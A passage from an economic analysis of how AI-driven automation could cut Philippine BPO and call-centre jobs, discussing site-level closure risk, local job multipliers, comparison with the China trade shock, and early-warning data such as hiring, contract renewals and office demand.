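Dividing job losses among regions in proportion to their BPO employment assumes that every region loses the same percentage of its BPO jobs. But clients cancel whole contracts, and providers close whole sites. In the official data, the average establishment in customer relationship management, which includes much call-centre work, has 1,043 workers.

Take an invented city with 100,000 workers and five BPO sites, each employing 1,000 people. If every site has a 10% chance of closing by 2028, the expected loss is 500 jobs, or 0.5% of local employment. That is the one result the city cannot have, because it loses jobs a thousand at a time:

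| Sites that close | Probability | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0 |
| One | 33% | 1,000 |
| Two or more | 8% | 2,000 or more |

These probabilities assume that the closures are unrelated. If all five sites served the same American telecoms company, the small city would be more likely to lose none of them and also more likely to lose all of them. In Metro Manila, with hundreds of sites, the actual loss would usually be much closer to 10%, so the proportional method is reasonable there. The mayor of the small city would learn more from a list of the five sites' clients.

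### Jobs that depend on BPO wages

BPO workers' wages also support jobs in local shops, restaurants and transport. IBPAP claims that each BPO job creates 2.5 others, but its summary gives no method. The Philippine Star's *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* reports up to three million indirect jobs from 1.1 million direct ones, and Gita-Carlos reports 6.3 million from 2.5 million. Both sets of figures come from the same industry plan, so they don't independently support IBPAP's claim.

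Pay data from the Philippine Statistics Authority allow a rough check. In 2021, the average IT-BPM worker received ₱440,411, and total pay was 44% of the industry's revenue. If a worker spends half of that pay at local businesses, and every ₱400,000 in sales supports one local job, each BPO job supports about 0.55 others. To support 2.5, each BPO job would have to generate ₱1 million in local sales, about as much as the average worker brings in from clients.

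Those assumptions may be too cautious. If ₱200,000 in sales supports a job in a market stall or small shop, the same wages support 1.1 jobs. Shopkeepers also spend some of their earnings locally, and BPO offices pay for rent, security and cleaning. A range of 0.5 to 2.5 jobs seems reasonable, but the upper end is hard to believe for a single region because some of the money is spent elsewhere.

For Central Visayas, this range means between 13,000 and 64,000 lost jobs on top of the 25,700 in BPO. This assumes that the spending of the displaced BPO workers disappears. If those workers found jobs at the average pay in support services, ₱293,740, they would earn a third less than the average IT-BPM worker, so much of their spending would continue.

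### How well does the China shock fit?

The China shock is a fairly good guide to who would lose if Philippine BPO shrank, but a weaker guide to where they would be. It also probably makes the recovery look easier than it would be.

In the United States, many of the hardest-hit places were small industrial areas with few graduates. Metro Manila has 57.3% of Philippine support-service jobs, compared with 42.6% of all jobs in a broader Philippine Statistics Authority release, so it is more exposed than average. But it also has more alternative employers than anywhere else in the country. A smaller provincial centre such as Bacolod or Iloilo could be more like the hard-hit American areas, though the official figures are too broad to test this.

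Because of staff turnover, the job losses would probably fall mostly on new graduates, of whom the country has about 850,000 a year. Losing 185,000 jobs over three years means losing about 62,000 a year, or 3% of the workforce. Even if only 10% of workers left the industry each year, firms could shrink that much without dismissing anyone and still hire more than 120,000 people annually. Similarly, more than half of the fall in American manufacturing employment came from young people who never entered the industry. High turnover doesn't help workers at a site that closes, however.

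The industry recruits heavily from new graduates, so its workers are probably younger than American factory workers were. They have more years to learn another occupation, but less money saved and less experience.

Moving may help call-centre workers less than it would help American furniture workers, who could at least in principle move to a city where other industries were growing. A call-centre worker who leaves Iloilo for Manila would be looking for work in the city with the most job losses. Remote work could help, since an agent can join a distant employer without moving, but not if employers everywhere are cutting the same job.

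The safety net is also weaker in the Philippines. In the United States, pensions and public health insurance may have brought enough outside money into the exposed towns to support new healthcare jobs. A Filipino worker on floating status can go six months without pay. Unions are campaigning for a Magna Carta for BPO Workers to close what they call a 1974 loophole, according to Nearshore Americas. The measure would protect workers whose client cancels a contract, but it would not replace the export income their city lost.

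Cheaper Chinese goods also benefited American shoppers, including those in the towns that lost factories, whereas most of the savings from automating a Manila call centre would go abroad. Filipinos would benefit from using AI in their own businesses, but they could do that even if they kept the bank's contract.

Filipinos outside the industry could lose too. In 2022, IBPAP described it as the country's second-largest source of foreign exchange. A large fall in the industry's earnings could weaken the peso and make imported fuel and food more expensive nationwide. A weaker peso would make Filipino agents cheaper for foreign clients, which could save some of their jobs. Like the missing intercept, these effects would not appear in a comparison between regions, and the table of regional losses does not include them.

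### Better data and early signs

Official figures arrive too late to serve as a warning. The statistics authority published its IT-BPM results for 2021 in November 2023. With the same delay, the results for 2026 will appear in late 2028, when most of the forecast period is over.

The most useful missing figure is the number of BPO workers in each city, broken down by type of work, client country and the year the client contract they work on ends. Providers are unlikely to publish this for individual clients, but they could give it to IBPAP or the government, which could publish totals for each city. A city where half the jobs depend on contracts ending in 2028 needs to prepare sooner than one where a tenth do.

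Entry-level hiring is probably the earliest sign, because firms can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. In a Straits Times commentary, J.C. Punongbayan also recommends watching opportunities for new entrants. But hiring can fall simply because fewer people are quitting, so the figures need to include leavers as well.

Contract renewals are closer to the client's decision, but counting them misses reductions in staff, since a bank that renews for 400 agents instead of 1,000 has still renewed. Cruz reports that clients are already taking longer to commit to offshore investments, and that IBPAP attributes this to rival locations such as Egypt, South Africa and Colombia. If those countries gain the lost work, AI is probably not the main cause of the loss.

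Data on office space by city would help show which places are losing work. IBPAP reports that the industry accounted for 44% of active demand for offices in the second quarter of 2022. Since then, firms may have given up space because more people work from home, and a provider can keep paying for an empty office until the lease ends. A sudden fall in one city is therefore more informative than a slow national decline.

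Export receipts would show whether foreign demand is falling, but they need checking too. In the official survey, only 37% of the industry's revenue in 2021 came from transactions outside the country. That is surprisingly low for an export industry, possibly because some foreign clients pay through a local subsidiary. A forecaster would also need the price of an hour of service, because a 10% fall in receipts could mean that clients are buying less work or paying less for the same amount.
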